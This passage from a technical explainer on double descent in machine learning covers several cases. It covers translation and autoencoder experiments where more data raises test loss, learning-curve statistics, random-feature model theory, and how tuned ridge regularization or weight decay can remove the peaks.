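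The main evidence for this role is that the two events coincide. Similar neurons appeared in the smaller networks shortly before the millionth epoch, but those networks showed no second descent by the end of the run. A more direct test would be to silence the neuron in the largest network and check whether test loss rises again.

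## Translation models trained on 4,000 and 18,000 sentences: when more data hurts

A deep network can also get worse when its training set grows while its size and training procedure stay the same. In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues found translation models that did worse when trained on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000.

### The 2019 experiment

The models were transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Half of the network processes a German sentence, and the other half generates the English translation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The sentence pairs came from IWSLT'14, a standard collection of about 160,000 translated sentences from public talks. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the network's size by changing its embedding dimension, the number of values used to represent each token, and trained every network to completion. They measured test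 loss, which is low when the network assigns high probability to the tokens of the reference translation.

Training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a lower test loss than training on 4,000 at most model sizes, but the loss peaked at a larger model size. As a result, over a range of intermediate sizes, models trained on 4.5 times as much data had a higher test loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained two transformers of fixed size, varying only the number of sentence pairs. For both, there was a range in which adding pairs raised the test loss.

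The experimenters added no label noise, but translation data probably contains some anyway, because a German sentence usually has several good English translations and the training set includes only one. A network that fits every pair exactly has to memorize arbitrary choices of wording, which may do much the same damage as memorizing wrong labels.

In a blog post about the paper, the researchers point out that the result rules out the natural conjecture that a network trained on $n+1$ samples always does at least as well as one trained on $n$. They did not add pairs one at a time, but if the expected loss is higher at 18,000 pairs than at 4,000, at least one of the 14,000 single-pair additions in between must raise it.

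### How the two effects of added data combine

Adding data lowers the error curve and moves its peak towards larger models. A later study of transformers helps to estimate the size of this shift. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. The amount of information the models memorized grew with the data set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. With both random strings and real text, double descent began when the information in the data set exceeded this capacity.

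If each example carries $b$ bits that the model has to memorize, a model with $P$ parameters reaches its threshold at roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3.6\,P}{b}.$$

Fitting 4.5 times as many examples then takes about 4.5 times as many parameters. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its embedding dimension, so the peak would move to networks about twice as wide.

Whether this shift outweighs the general improvement depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose that, around the peak and beyond it, the extra data multiplies the loss by a factor $c$ below 1 and stretches the curve by a factor $k$ in width. The new loss at width $w$ is then

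$$E_{\text{new}}(w) = c\,E_{\text{old}}(w/k),$$

and the extra data makes the network worse whenever $E_{\text{old}}(w/k) > E_{\text{old}}(w)/c$. With $c = 0.8$ and $k = 2$, this happens if halving the network's width would have raised its loss on the original data by more than 25%. Differences this large are likely only on the steep part of the second descent. Far past the peak the curve is nearly flat, so more data helps. It also helps very small networks, but the formula does not apply to them, because their errors come mainly from patterns they cannot express at any sample count.

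The harm also depends on keeping the same model size when data is added. The lowest test loss across model sizes normally falls with more data, so repeating the sweep over model sizes on the larger training set should still give a better model.

### The plateau in image classifiers, and the choice of measure

In the 5-layer CNNs on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled. Doubling or even quadrupling the number of training images did not reduce test error over a range of widths near the threshold, though it did for much narrower and much wider networks.

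One possible reason for the difference is that the CNN curves show error rates, while the translation curves show a loss based on probabilities. An error rate counts every mistake equally, however confident the network was. Near the threshold, networks make many confident mistakes. The loss penalizes these heavily, so it can rise even if the number of mistakes does not.

*Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) reports such a split between measures in analog hardware with 32 adjustable parameters, trained to separate two classes of points. Its classifications improved as the number of training points grew, but its test loss, which penalizes very wrong answers more than slightly wrong ones, peaked at five points. To fit about five points, the network had to draw sharp, erratic boundaries. With 32 points, it could no longer fit them all and drew blurrier boundaries, which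 produced fewer very wrong answers.

The choice of measure can also make a peak disappear. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2025) proves that in linear regression with normally distributed features and noise, the expected log-loss of the maximum-likelihood model never rises with more samples. Yet the squared error of least squares has a peak in the same setting. The results differ because log-loss also depends on the model's estimate of the noise. With no more samples than features, the model fits its data perfectly and estimates the noise as zero, so any wrong prediction has infinite log-loss. The log-loss curve therefore starts at infinity instead of rising to a peak.

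### More data always helped under optimal early stopping

With optimal early stopping, Nakkiran and colleagues found no setting in which more samples hurt, but they said they knew of no reason why it could not happen.

Early stopping might work here by keeping EMC below $n$, which happens if the best checkpoint comes before the network has fitted its training set. Adding samples then only moves the network further from the threshold, so there is no peak to shift and only the general improvement from more data remains. The regression with 1,000 features behaves this way too.

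In the 2019 experiments, early stopping worked at least as well against the peak in sample count as against the peaks in model size and training time. This qualifies the common view that it controls the other two peaks but can do little about the sample-count peak. The only peak reported to persist despite early stopping was in model size, for ResNet18s on clean CIFAR-100. That setting is also a good place to look for a case where more data hurts even with optimal early stopping. If the model-size peak survives, extra data could move it onto a slightly larger network.

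However, the evidence covers only a few data sets and architectures, and in practice people can only approximate optimal early stopping. Someone with 4,000 sentence pairs has to find the stopping point with a validation set taken from those pairs, and losing that training data is a considerable drawback when there is so little of it.

Some other methods are guaranteed not to get worse, on average, with more data. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* recounts that a suitably defined Bayes-optimal method has this guarantee if its prior assumptions are correct. Some methods have the guarantee and still approach the best possible error as data grows, which answers a question posed in a 1997 textbook. These results do not cover a neural network stopped at its best checkpoint.

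### Larger translation data sets

Most work on translation uses far more data than the 2019 experiment. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) trained English-to-German transformers with 170 to 800 million parameters on 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs, and fitted the test loss with a formula that can only fall as data increases. The formula therefore could not have shown a peak, although a large peak would have made it fit poorly.

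These runs probably spanned the interpolation threshold. If translation models store as much per parameter as the language models Morris and colleagues tested, the smallest network could hold about 600 million bits. That is about 1,200 bits per pair for 500,000 sentence pairs, more than enough to memorize pairs that average 55 tokens, but only about one bit per pair for 512 million. If there was no peak in between, a likely explanation is that training ended before the networks had memorized their data.

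Large language models are usually far from the threshold. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes. Even after tenfold compression, the text would be almost 200 times that size.

Newer data on small translation sets could show whether the 2019 result recurs in other languages. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) collected learning curves, which plot performance against the number of training examples, for 30 language pairs. Fourteen of these had too little data to go beyond a million sentences. Anyone looking for a peak in the curves would need to check the network size at each point, because the paper specifies its six-layer architecture only for training sets of at least 10,000 sentence pairs.

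More translation data can also hurt for a reason unrelated to double descent. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) fine-tuned existing language models by training them further on sentence pairs. Larger fine-tuning sets kept improving general translation quality but increasingly eroded other abilities that make language models useful for translation. Mixing in text in a single language remedied this. A larger network or an even larger set of sentence pairs can carry a model past a double-descent peak, but would not necessarily help here.

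### Autoencoders: 5,000 samples against 10,000

The sample-count peak can also occur without labels. In *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to compress an input through a narrow layer and reconstruct it. They generated data with a simple hidden structure, added noise to some of the training samples, and tested reconstruction on clean samples.

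With noise in 70% of the training samples, 10,000 samples gave a higher test loss than 5,000 for some model sizes. As in translation, the larger training set moved the peak towards larger models. When Rahimi and colleagues fixed the model size and added samples, test loss sometimes showed a full double descent and sometimes rose and fell less regularly.

The comparison of 5,000 and 10,000 samples used extreme noise, about 32 times as powerful as the signal. In related experiments on model size, the peak disappeared when at most 20% of the samples were noisy, or when noise and signal were equally strong. The results show that the sample-count peak can occur without labels, but they do not suggest that it is common in ordinary data.

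Rahimi and colleagues also proved that linear autoencoders have no double descent in model size, because their test loss can only fall as the narrowest layer widens. The proof assumes enough samples to span every input dimension, so it doesn't show what happens as the sample count crosses that threshold.

### How common are rising learning curves?

The broadest count comes from *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of learning curves for 32 learning methods on 265 tabular classification data sets. Training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% at a time, and each curve averages 25 repeats. Yan and colleagues count a curve as rising if its largest increase in error between any two training-set sizes is statistically significant after correcting for the large number of pairs.

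Error rose significantly with more data in 9.6% of the curves. The database records peaks, where the error later falls again, in 5.7% of the curves, and dips in performance, where the error has not recovered by the largest training set, in 6.9%. Only the peaks match sample-count double descent, although some of the dips might turn out to be peaks if the curves were longer.

These averages depend heavily on which methods the database includes. The table gives the percentage of curves with each pattern for some of these methods when the features are not rescaled.

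| Method | Significant rise | Peak | Dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 32.5 | 24.5 | 7.2 |
| Ridge classifier | 14.7 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| Plain neural network | 21.1 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 48.3 | 7.9 | 46.4 |
| Random forest | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| RealMLP (neural network with improved defaults) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
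| TabPFN v2 (pretrained transformer) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| TabNet (deep network) | 17.4 | 42.3 | 4.2 |

Some methods have more peaks than significant rises because the tests for the two differ in strictness. With a false-positive rate of up to 5%, the overall figure of 5.7% for peaks is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is much stronger for linear discriminant analysis, a classical linear classifier. Yan and colleagues found peaks in 37.5% of its curves on the 72 most carefully chosen data sets, typically where the number of samples was about equal to the number of features, as in the regression with 1,000 features. The true share is probably higher, because about 15% of those data sets have fewer than 16 features, so their curves start too late to show the peak.

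The ridge classifier fits class labels by least squares with a ridge penalty. Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 cut its share of peaks from 10.6% to 1.9%, possibly because a fixed penalty restrains the fit more when feature values are small. Rescaling had no such effect on linear discriminant analysis.

Most of the plain neural network's peaks come from the way training divides examples into small batches. At certain sample counts, the last batch contains only one or a few examples, which disrupts training. The peaks occurred at those counts and largely disappeared when Yan and colleagues standardized the features. TabNet's irregular curves mostly reflect sudden improvements at small sample counts, and its default settings probably suit larger data sets.

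CatBoost, RealMLP and TabPFN v2 hardly ever got worse with more data. The comparison somewhat favours RealMLP and TabPFN v2, because their developers used some of the same data sets to design them. The TabPFN v2 results also cover only the 210 smaller data sets. Even so, someone using a good modern method on tabular data is unlikely to encounter a sample-count peak.

The benefit of collecting more data is harder to forecast when a curve rises. When Yan and colleagues fitted a standard power-law formula to the curves, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for curves with a significant rise as for the others.

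All the methods in the database ran with default settings, and Yan and colleagues do not establish how many of the rises would remain after tuning. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for large networks trained to completion on text or images. Doing so would take a lot of computation, since every point on a curve needs its own training runs, and the database of mostly small models already took 800,000 hours of processor time.

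## A solvable network that shows all three forms

Nobody can calculate a deep network's test error in advance, so each form of double descent has so far needed its own experiments. Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, studied a network simple enough for this calculation. Their formulas give its test error at every moment of training, for any ratio of parameters, samples and input dimensions, and predict all three forms of double descent.

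### The random-feature model

The network has two layers. The first multiplies an input $x$, made up of $d$ independent random numbers, by random weights $\theta_j$ and passes each result through a nonlinear activation function $g$. Training never changes this layer. It adjusts only the second layer's weights $a_1, \dots, a_p$, which combine the $p$ hidden units into a prediction:

$$\hat y(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\, g(\langle \theta_j, x\rangle).$$

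The network therefore has $p$ trainable parameters, and $p$ can differ from $d$. The labels follow a linear rule with noise, $y = \langle \beta, x\rangle + \eta$, where $\beta$ has norm 1 and the noise $\eta$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Training uses gradient descent with infinitely small steps to minimize the squared error plus a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$.

When $p$, $n$ and $d$ are all large, each hidden unit behaves like a linear function of the input plus independent noise, $\mu\langle\theta_j,x\rangle + \nu\xi_j$. Here $\mu$ measures the linear part of $g$ and $\nu$ the rest. For ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\nu$ about 0.3. With this substitution, known as Gaussian equivalence, the test error becomes

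$$\sigma^2 + \|\beta - \mu w\|^2 + \nu^2\,\frac{\|a\|^2}{p}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\theta_j.$$

The middle term is the distance between the true rule and the linear rule the network has learned. The last term is the noise that the nonlinear parts of the hidden units add to every prediction. This noise grows with the size of the trained weights.

As in linear regression, training splits into independent directions. Let $H$ be the matrix of hidden-unit outputs on the training set and $\omega$ an eigenvalue of $H^TH/p$, which is a squared singular value of $H$ divided by $p$. Along that direction, the weight at time $t$ is

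$$a(t) = e^{-(\omega+\delta)t}\,a(0) + \frac{1 - e^{-(\omega+\delta)t}}{\omega+\delta}\,c, \qquad \delta = \frac{\lambda n}{p},$$

where $c$ depends on the training labels. The starting weight fades while the fit to the data grows. Time enters only through these exponentials, so what remains is to average over the random matrices. Bodin and Macris wrote this problem as an equation for a 13-by-13 matrix, and computer algebra reduced its 169 entries to ten equations, which they solved numerically.

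### Late peaks in model size and sample count

Bodin and Macris first fixed the number of samples at three times the number of input dimensions and varied $p$. At time $10^{10}$, the test error had the usual peak at $p = n$. Between times 1 and 10, just before this peak began to grow, the error of networks near the threshold reached a minimum that was lower than their error after full training. When Bodin and Macris fixed $p$ and varied $n$, the peak at $n = p$ also formed late, after a dip in the error, so stopping training early enough avoids both peaks.

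The delay comes from the same near-zero singular values that cause the peak in linear regression, because gradient descent fits those directions most slowly. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) derives how fast the peak grows in a similar model whose features have unequal variances. At exactly $p = n$, the growing part of the error increases as $\sqrt t$, so training four times as long doubles it. At any other fixed ratio of $p$ to $n$, the growth eventually stops. The regression with 1,000 features follows the same law. With 1,000 samples, its fitted noise is about $0.21\sqrt t$, which is 0.07 at the good stopping time of 0.1 and 2.1 at time 100.

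Yang and colleagues derived this growth for labels without noise. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, explain how test error can rise in that case. Each training step depends on two random matrices, one from the data and one from the first layer. When the numbers of samples and hidden units are both finite, a step that lowers the training error can move the learned rule away from the true one. If either number goes to infinity, its matrix stops distorting the steps and the test error can only fall. They present this as a different mechanism from small eigenvalues amplifying label noise, but the two may be similar, because signal that a model cannot express acts like label noise, as in linear regression.

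The best stopping time may not need to change in a sweep over the number of samples or features. In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026), it depends on the noise but not on either number, and simulations roughly agree. The best time is earlier when the data are noisier.

### A long, low bump in training time

For training time, Bodin and Macris found a long, low bump instead of a sharp peak when they used $p = 2n$, noisy labels, large random starting weights and a small ridge penalty. They had to plot it on a logarithmic time axis because the second descent takes exponentially longer to reach than the first. They compared this bump to the ResNet18 curves from 2019.

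The formula for $a(t)$ suggests that the second descent comes simply from the ridge penalty slowly shrinking some of the starting weights. When $p = 2n$, half of the directions have $\omega = 0$. As in linear regression, the data don't change the starting weights along these directions ($c = 0$), so only the penalty shrinks them. Their contribution to the test error falls as $e^{-2\delta t}$, which equals $e^{-\lambda t}$ here. The other directions converge within a few hundred units of time, and after that only this contribution changes. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the late drop comes at around time 10,000. A penalty ten times weaker delays it tenfold, and without a penalty it doesn't happen.

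Other plots by Bodin and Macris fit this explanation. In networks with many more parameters than samples, test error fell in two steps separated by a long plateau, while training error fell in only one. The length of the plateau depended on the strength of the penalty, and the second step seemed to vanish when the weights started at zero. Bodin and Macris compare the second step to grokking, in which a network's test accuracy jumps long after it has fitted its training set.

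If so, the resemblance to the ResNet18 curves may be only in shape. Heckel and Yilmaz attribute the second descent to features that the network learns slowly, not to the decay of its starting weights. But the same mathematics can also produce peaks from differences in learning speed. In *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model*, Bodin and Macris (2022) gave groups of features very different scales and obtained several peaks within one training run, without label noise.

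A second descent that takes this long is easy to miss in practice. Yang and colleagues trained language models for multiple epochs on fixed datasets of 10 to 100 million tokens. Validation loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs, then rose while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their minimum in fewer epochs. Early stopping suits these U-shaped validation curves, but the runs cannot rule out a second descent later in training.

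### Triple descent: a second peak in sample count

In linear regression the number of parameters $p$ equals the number of input dimensions $d$, so a peak at $n = p$ is also a peak at $n = d$. In the random-feature model $p$ and $d$ can differ, so test error plotted against sample count $n$ may have two peaks, a pattern known as triple descent. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) traced the peaks to different causes in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*.

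| | Linear peak | Nonlinear peak |
|---|---|---|
| Position | $n = d$ | $n = p$ |
| What grows | The learned linear rule, $\|w\|$ | The trained weights, $\|a\|$ |
| Source of the variance | Label noise only | Label noise and the random first layer |
| With clean labels | Disappears | Remains |
| Stronger ridge penalty, or averaging ten networks | Little effect | Much lower peak |
| During training | Forms early | Forms late |

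The two peaks appear together only under fairly unusual conditions. In one example, d'Ascoli and colleagues used the activation function tanh, which is about 92% linear by their measure, and label noise with five times the signal's variance. When the noise had half the signal's variance, the linear peak disappeared. Bodin and Macris used less noise, with 0.64 times the signal's variance, but an activation function that was about 99% linear.

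The linear peak is usually weak because the nonlinear parts of the hidden units act like a built-in ridge penalty, which keeps the eigenvalues of $H^TH/p$ from getting close to zero at $n = d$. The linear peak also forms first, because the directions behind it have moderately small eigenvalues and converge fairly soon, whereas those behind the nonlinear peak have eigenvalues near zero and take much longer. Bodin and Macris saw this order in their solution, and d'Ascoli and colleagues saw it in three-layer networks trained for 1,000 epochs on artificial data with 196 inputs. A stopping time early enough to avoid the nonlinear peak may therefore be too late to avoid the linear one.

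Data with more structure can produce more peaks. In the 2022 model, when three equally large groups of features have very different scales, the fully trained model has peaks at $n = d/3$ and $n = 2d/3$ even with clean labels. At the first peak, there are just enough samples to fit the strongest group, and the weaker groups act as noise. The peaks seem less distinct with real images. When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with heavy label noise, they found a broad region of overfitting at $n < d$ instead of one clear linear peak. The sample count at the nonlinear peak also grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

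### What the solution assumes

The true rule is linear, and the first layer is not trained. The model therefore leaves out feature learning, which is most of what a deep network does during training, and cannot show how a peak changes when the features improve. It also does not cover multilayer training, which Bodin and Macris call a challenging extension.

The calculation is also not a complete proof. Bodin and Macris assume concentration, where the relevant random quantities in a very large network settle at their averages, and Gaussian equivalence, versions of which other researchers have proved under fairly weak conditions. Mei and Montanari rigorously derived the error for fully trained networks in 2019. For earlier times in training, the main support comes from simulations, which matched the predicted curves more closely as $d$ rose from 200 to 1,000. In 2022, Bodin and Macris also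 predicted test error throughout training for a model that learned to tell even from odd digits in MNIST, so the approach is not limited to artificial inputs.

Yang and colleagues have since proved an error bound for their own approximation, which covers training in small batches over repeated epochs. For a fixed number of steps and a small enough learning rate, the error in the predicted loss shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt p + 1/\sqrt B$, where $B$ is the batch size. Because the number of steps is fixed, the theorem gives little assurance that the approximation is accurate at the very late times when the peaks become large.

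### The data-compression account

Cheng and Spiegel took a different approach in November 2026 and looked for a statement that would also cover deep networks. Their starting point is that a model's predicted probabilities can serve as a code for compressing data. A label to which the model gives probability $q$ takes $-\log q$ units to encode, so test cross-entropy is the average code length for new labels. They proved that the excess over the shortest possible average length is at most the sum of four terms:

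- **Approximation and shift:** the change in the trained model's excess loss when the closest distribution the model can represent replaces the true one. It is zero if the model can represent the truth.
- **Batch regret:** the unavoidable worst-case cost of not knowing the right weights in advance. It can only grow or stay the same as the set of possible models expands.
- **Prior cost:** the extra worst-case cost of a particular Bayes predictor, which averages over all possible weights according to how well they fit the data and a prior assumption about them.
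- **Gap to the Bayes predictor:** the largest extra cost, over all the distributions the model can represent, of using one trained network instead of that average.

Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the last term causes most of the peak. They tested this on the 5-layer CNNs with entirely random labels, for which the first term is zero. To approximate the Bayes predictor, they added noise to training so that each run moved among plausible weights, then averaged the predictions from eight runs. At the peak, single networks had a cross-entropy of 8.66, while the averaged predictions had 2.303, almost exactly the best possible value.

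This is good evidence that nearly all of the excess loss there comes from relying on a single network, but it does not explain why the gap is largest at the threshold. The gap is defined as the difference between two predictors, so a peak in only one of them has to appear in the gap. Cheng and Spiegel calculated such a peak exactly in a toy model that estimates probabilities in a growing number of bins. For the CNNs, they did not estimate the batch regret and prior cost, nor did they show that the bound is close to the actual loss, which matters because an upper bound can peak where the loss does not.

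For model size, the compression account offers a way to separate the contributions, with experiments that support it, but does not derive the peak in deep networks. For training time, the bound applies to any training rule, including one that stops early, but Cheng and Spiegel did not examine how its terms change during a run. The bound also holds for every sample count, but they varied only the width of the CNNs and the size of random forests, and derived no condition under which more data would raise the loss. The random-feature solution gives the height and timing of the peak in all three cases, but only for a network that cannot learn its own features.

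## Tuned regularization: can it make more data always help?

Penalizing large weights, like stopping early, restrains a fit. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran and colleagues showed that, for one kind of data, ridge regression with the best penalty is sample-monotone, meaning that adding a sample never raises its expected test error. This guarantee does not extend to all data, and for deep networks the evidence is experimental.

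### The proof for features of equal variance

The setting is the same as in the regression with 1,000 features: $d$ independent, normally distributed features of variance 1, true weights $\beta$ and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize

$$\|X\hat\beta - y\|^2 + \lambda\|\hat\beta\|^2.$$

Along a direction with singular value $s$, least squares gives the estimate $b + \varepsilon/s$, and ridge regression multiplies this estimate by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$. The factor is close to 1 when $s^2$ is much larger than $\lambda$ and close to 0 when $s^2$ is much smaller. Like early stopping, the penalty therefore mostly suppresses the directions in which least squares amplifies noise most.

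Because all the features have the same variance, the true weights have no preferred direction relative to the data, and $b^2$ averages $\|\beta\|^2/d$ in every direction. The expected squared error along one direction is then

$$\frac{\lambda^2\|\beta\|^2/d + \sigma^2 s^2}{(s^2+\lambda)^2},$$

where the first part comes from shrinking the true weight and the second from fitting noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best penalty,

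$$\lambda^* = \frac{d\sigma^2}{\|\beta\|^2}.$$

The best penalty does not depend on the singular value, so the same penalty is best for every direction, which is not true of a single stopping time. That penalty is also best for every sample count.

With the best penalty, the error along a direction simplifies to $\sigma^2/(s^2+\lambda^*)$, which falls as $s$ grows. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, when a matrix gains a row, its new $i$-th largest singular value lies between the old $i$-th and the old $(i-1)$-th, so no singular value can fall. Another sample therefore cannot raise the error along any direction, so the average over training sets cannot rise either.

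Without a penalty, this argument fails when a new sample only weakly covers a direction that the data had missed. The error along that direction then jumps from $\|\beta\|^2/d$ to $\sigma^2/s^2$. With the best penalty, the error starts at the same value and can only fall.

Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 500 features, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\|\beta\| = 1$. The best penalty is $500 \times 0.25 / 1 = 125$. The table shows the excess error for four penalties, using an approximation that is accurate for large $d$.

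| Samples | No penalty | $\lambda = 5$ | $\lambda = 125$ (best) | $\lambda = 500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 450 | 2.35 | 1.08 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 500 | unbounded | 1.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

A penalty of 5 leaves a smaller peak, while a penalty of 500 reduces accuracy somewhat but produces no peak. A second theorem in the paper guarantees that there is no peak for any penalty above the best one, and its proof also covers penalties down to half the best value. When $\sigma$ and $\|\beta\|$ can only be guessed, a penalty that is too strong is therefore safer than one that is too weak.

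The theorem holds for every $n$ and $d$, not only in the limit of large data sets, and for every fixed $\beta$. By contrast, the guarantee for Bayes-optimal methods covers only an average over many possible true weights, so the error can still rise for some of them.

The best penalty is constant only if the program sums the squared errors. Many programs average them instead, which divides the best penalty by $n$, so their users have to weaken the penalty as the data set grows.

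### Larger models and a test on images

A matching theorem covers model size. Suppose the label depends on $D$ features of equal variance, and the model uses only $p$ random combinations of them. The omitted part of the signal acts as noise, so the best penalty becomes

$$\lambda^* = \frac{D\sigma^2}{\|\beta\|^2} + (D - p).$$

The paper's formula has an extra factor of $D/p$, which appears to be a slip, because the paper's own result for a fixed set of features leads to the version above. The theorem still holds. Adding a feature to the model reduces the omitted signal by $\|\beta\|^2/D$ and adds one direction to the fit, whose error is at most $\|\beta\|^2/D$. The errors along the other directions cannot rise, by the same interlacing argument, so the total error cannot rise.

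In the earlier example with 40 samples, 100 features and clean labels, the best penalty equals the number of omitted features. With that penalty, the average test error is 1 with no features, about 0.88 with 38 and 0.60 with all 100. Without a penalty, the model with 38 features had an error of 24.

To test whether deep networks behave similarly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained 5-layer CNNs of different widths on CIFAR-100 with data augmentation and no added label noise. They trained each network for a million steps and varied the strength of weight decay across runs. With little or no weight decay, the double descent peak in test error appeared. With the best weight decay for each width, test error mostly fell as the networks got wider.

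No single weight decay value was best at every width, and a value chosen for one width could leave a peak in test error at another. A parameter sweep therefore has to vary width and weight decay together. Tuning both is harder with few validation examples.

Early stopping had failed to remove the peak in a different setting, with ResNet18s and Adam, so it is unclear whether weight decay would have worked there. The weight decay experiment also varied the width of the networks, not the number of images, so it does not test whether tuned weight decay keeps a deep network's test error from rising as images are added. The closest evidence in the paper comes from a random-feature model with 500 features, trained on small pictures of clothing. With the best penalty, its test error fell steadily as the training set grew, and roughly the same penalty was best at every training set size.

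### A counterexample with two features

For some kinds of data, more samples can increase ridge regression's expected test error, even with the best penalty for each sample count. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two features, only one of which is active in each example. With probability 98%, the first feature and the label both equal 1. Otherwise, the second feature equals 1 and the label is $+20$ or $-20$ at random. The true weights are 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. No predictor can have an expected squared error below 8, because 2% of the labels are noise with a variance of 400.

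With one training sample, the best penalty is about 0.167 and the test error is just below 8.157. With two, the best penalty is about 0.643 and the error is just above 8.179. The error above 8 has three parts:

| Source of error | One sample | Two samples |
|---|---|---|
| No sample of the clean feature | 0.0196 | 0.0004 |
| Shrinking the clean feature's weight | 0.0196 | 0.0615 |
| Fitting noise through the other feature | 0.1176 | 0.1172 |
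| Total | 0.1568 | 0.1791 |

One sample of the clean feature determines its weight exactly, so a second sample usually adds no information. But it nearly doubles the chance of drawing a noisy example, from 2% to 4%. With the old penalty of 0.167, the error from fitting noise would also roughly double, to 0.23. A penalty almost four times as strong prevents this, but it also shrinks the clean feature's weight, which needed no penalty.

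The failure comes from using one penalty for two features with very different noise. If the learner could leave the first feature unpenalized and force the second feature's weight to zero, only the first row of the table would remain, and the second sample would lower the error from 0.0196 to 0.0004.

The example doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires normally distributed features and the same amount of noise for every input. The increase is small, about 0.3% of the total error. But real measurements are often noisier for some inputs than for others, so the theorem's guarantee may not apply to them.

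### Features of unequal variance

Neither the theorem nor the counterexample covers the case where the noise is constant and the features are normally distributed with unequal variances. The true weights may then lie mostly along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, or mostly along those in which they vary little. The same penalty is not best for every direction, so the theorem's proof no longer works.

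Nakkiran and colleagues tried an example with 30 features, half with variance 10 and half with variance 1, in which nearly all of the signal came from a low-variance feature. Without a penalty, test error peaked at about 15 samples and again at 30. With the best penalty for each sample count, it fell steadily, although that penalty now changed with the number of samples. They conjectured that adding samples never raises the expected test error of optimally tuned ridge regression on any such data. They reduced the conjecture to a statement about random matrices, which they checked numerically in a variety of cases but could not prove.

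Changing the penalty avoids the problem. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, penalizing $\beta^T\Sigma\beta$ instead of $\|\beta\|^2$ is equivalent to transforming the features to be uncorrelated with equal variance and then penalizing $\|\beta\|^2$, so the original theorem applies. (The paper has $\Sigma^{-1}$ here, but its own change of variables gives $\Sigma$.) The method requires knowing $\Sigma$, which one can estimate from unlabelled examples, and these are often much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

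Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved a version of the conjecture in the limit where the numbers of features and samples go to infinity at a fixed ratio. If the strengths of signal and noise are held constant, the error with optimally tuned regularization never rises as the number of samples per feature increases. Their result does not require normally distributed features or a linear relationship between features and labels.

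The proof is indirect, because the error of ridge regression has no convenient form as a function of the penalty. Patil and Du instead analyzed the average of unpenalized minimum-norm least squares fits to every subset of $k$ samples. In the large-size limit, this average with the best $k$ has the same error as ridge regression with the best penalty. For any fixed $k$, a larger data set lowers the error of the average, and it also allows larger values of $k$. The error with the best $k$ therefore cannot rise as the data set grows, and neither can the best ridge error.

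This strongly supports the conjecture, but the original version concerns every finite number of samples and still appears to be open. Patil and Du leave finite data sets for future work. The tuning is essential. In the plots in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024), the error with the best-tuned penalty changes steadily with the ratio of features to samples, while the error with a fixed penalty may rise and fall. The same holds for the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares.

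### Language models trained on repeated text

Language-model developers have begun to face a similar tuning problem, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. They can use the extra computing power to train a larger model on the same text several times, but this makes overfitting more likely. They usually set weight decay to 0.1, a value that became standard when models saw most of their text only once.

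In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With weight decay at 0.1, the largest model had a higher validation loss than the one with 600 million parameters, even though they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size. When they also tuned weight decay, the loss fell steadily with size. The best weight decay values were 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 3.2, from the smallest model to the largest.

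These values are less extreme than they look, because the optimizer, AdamW, multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate and shrinks every weight by that fraction at each step. For the largest model, the fraction was at most 0.32%.

When all four sizes used the smallest model's best weight decay, the loss again failed to fall steadily as the models grew. As with the image classifiers, each size needed its own setting. However, the rise at weight decay 0.1 may not be double descent. Kim and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, and without results from larger models, nobody can tell whether the loss would have fallen again. Their largest model also had fewer layers than the next largest, which may have contributed to the rise.

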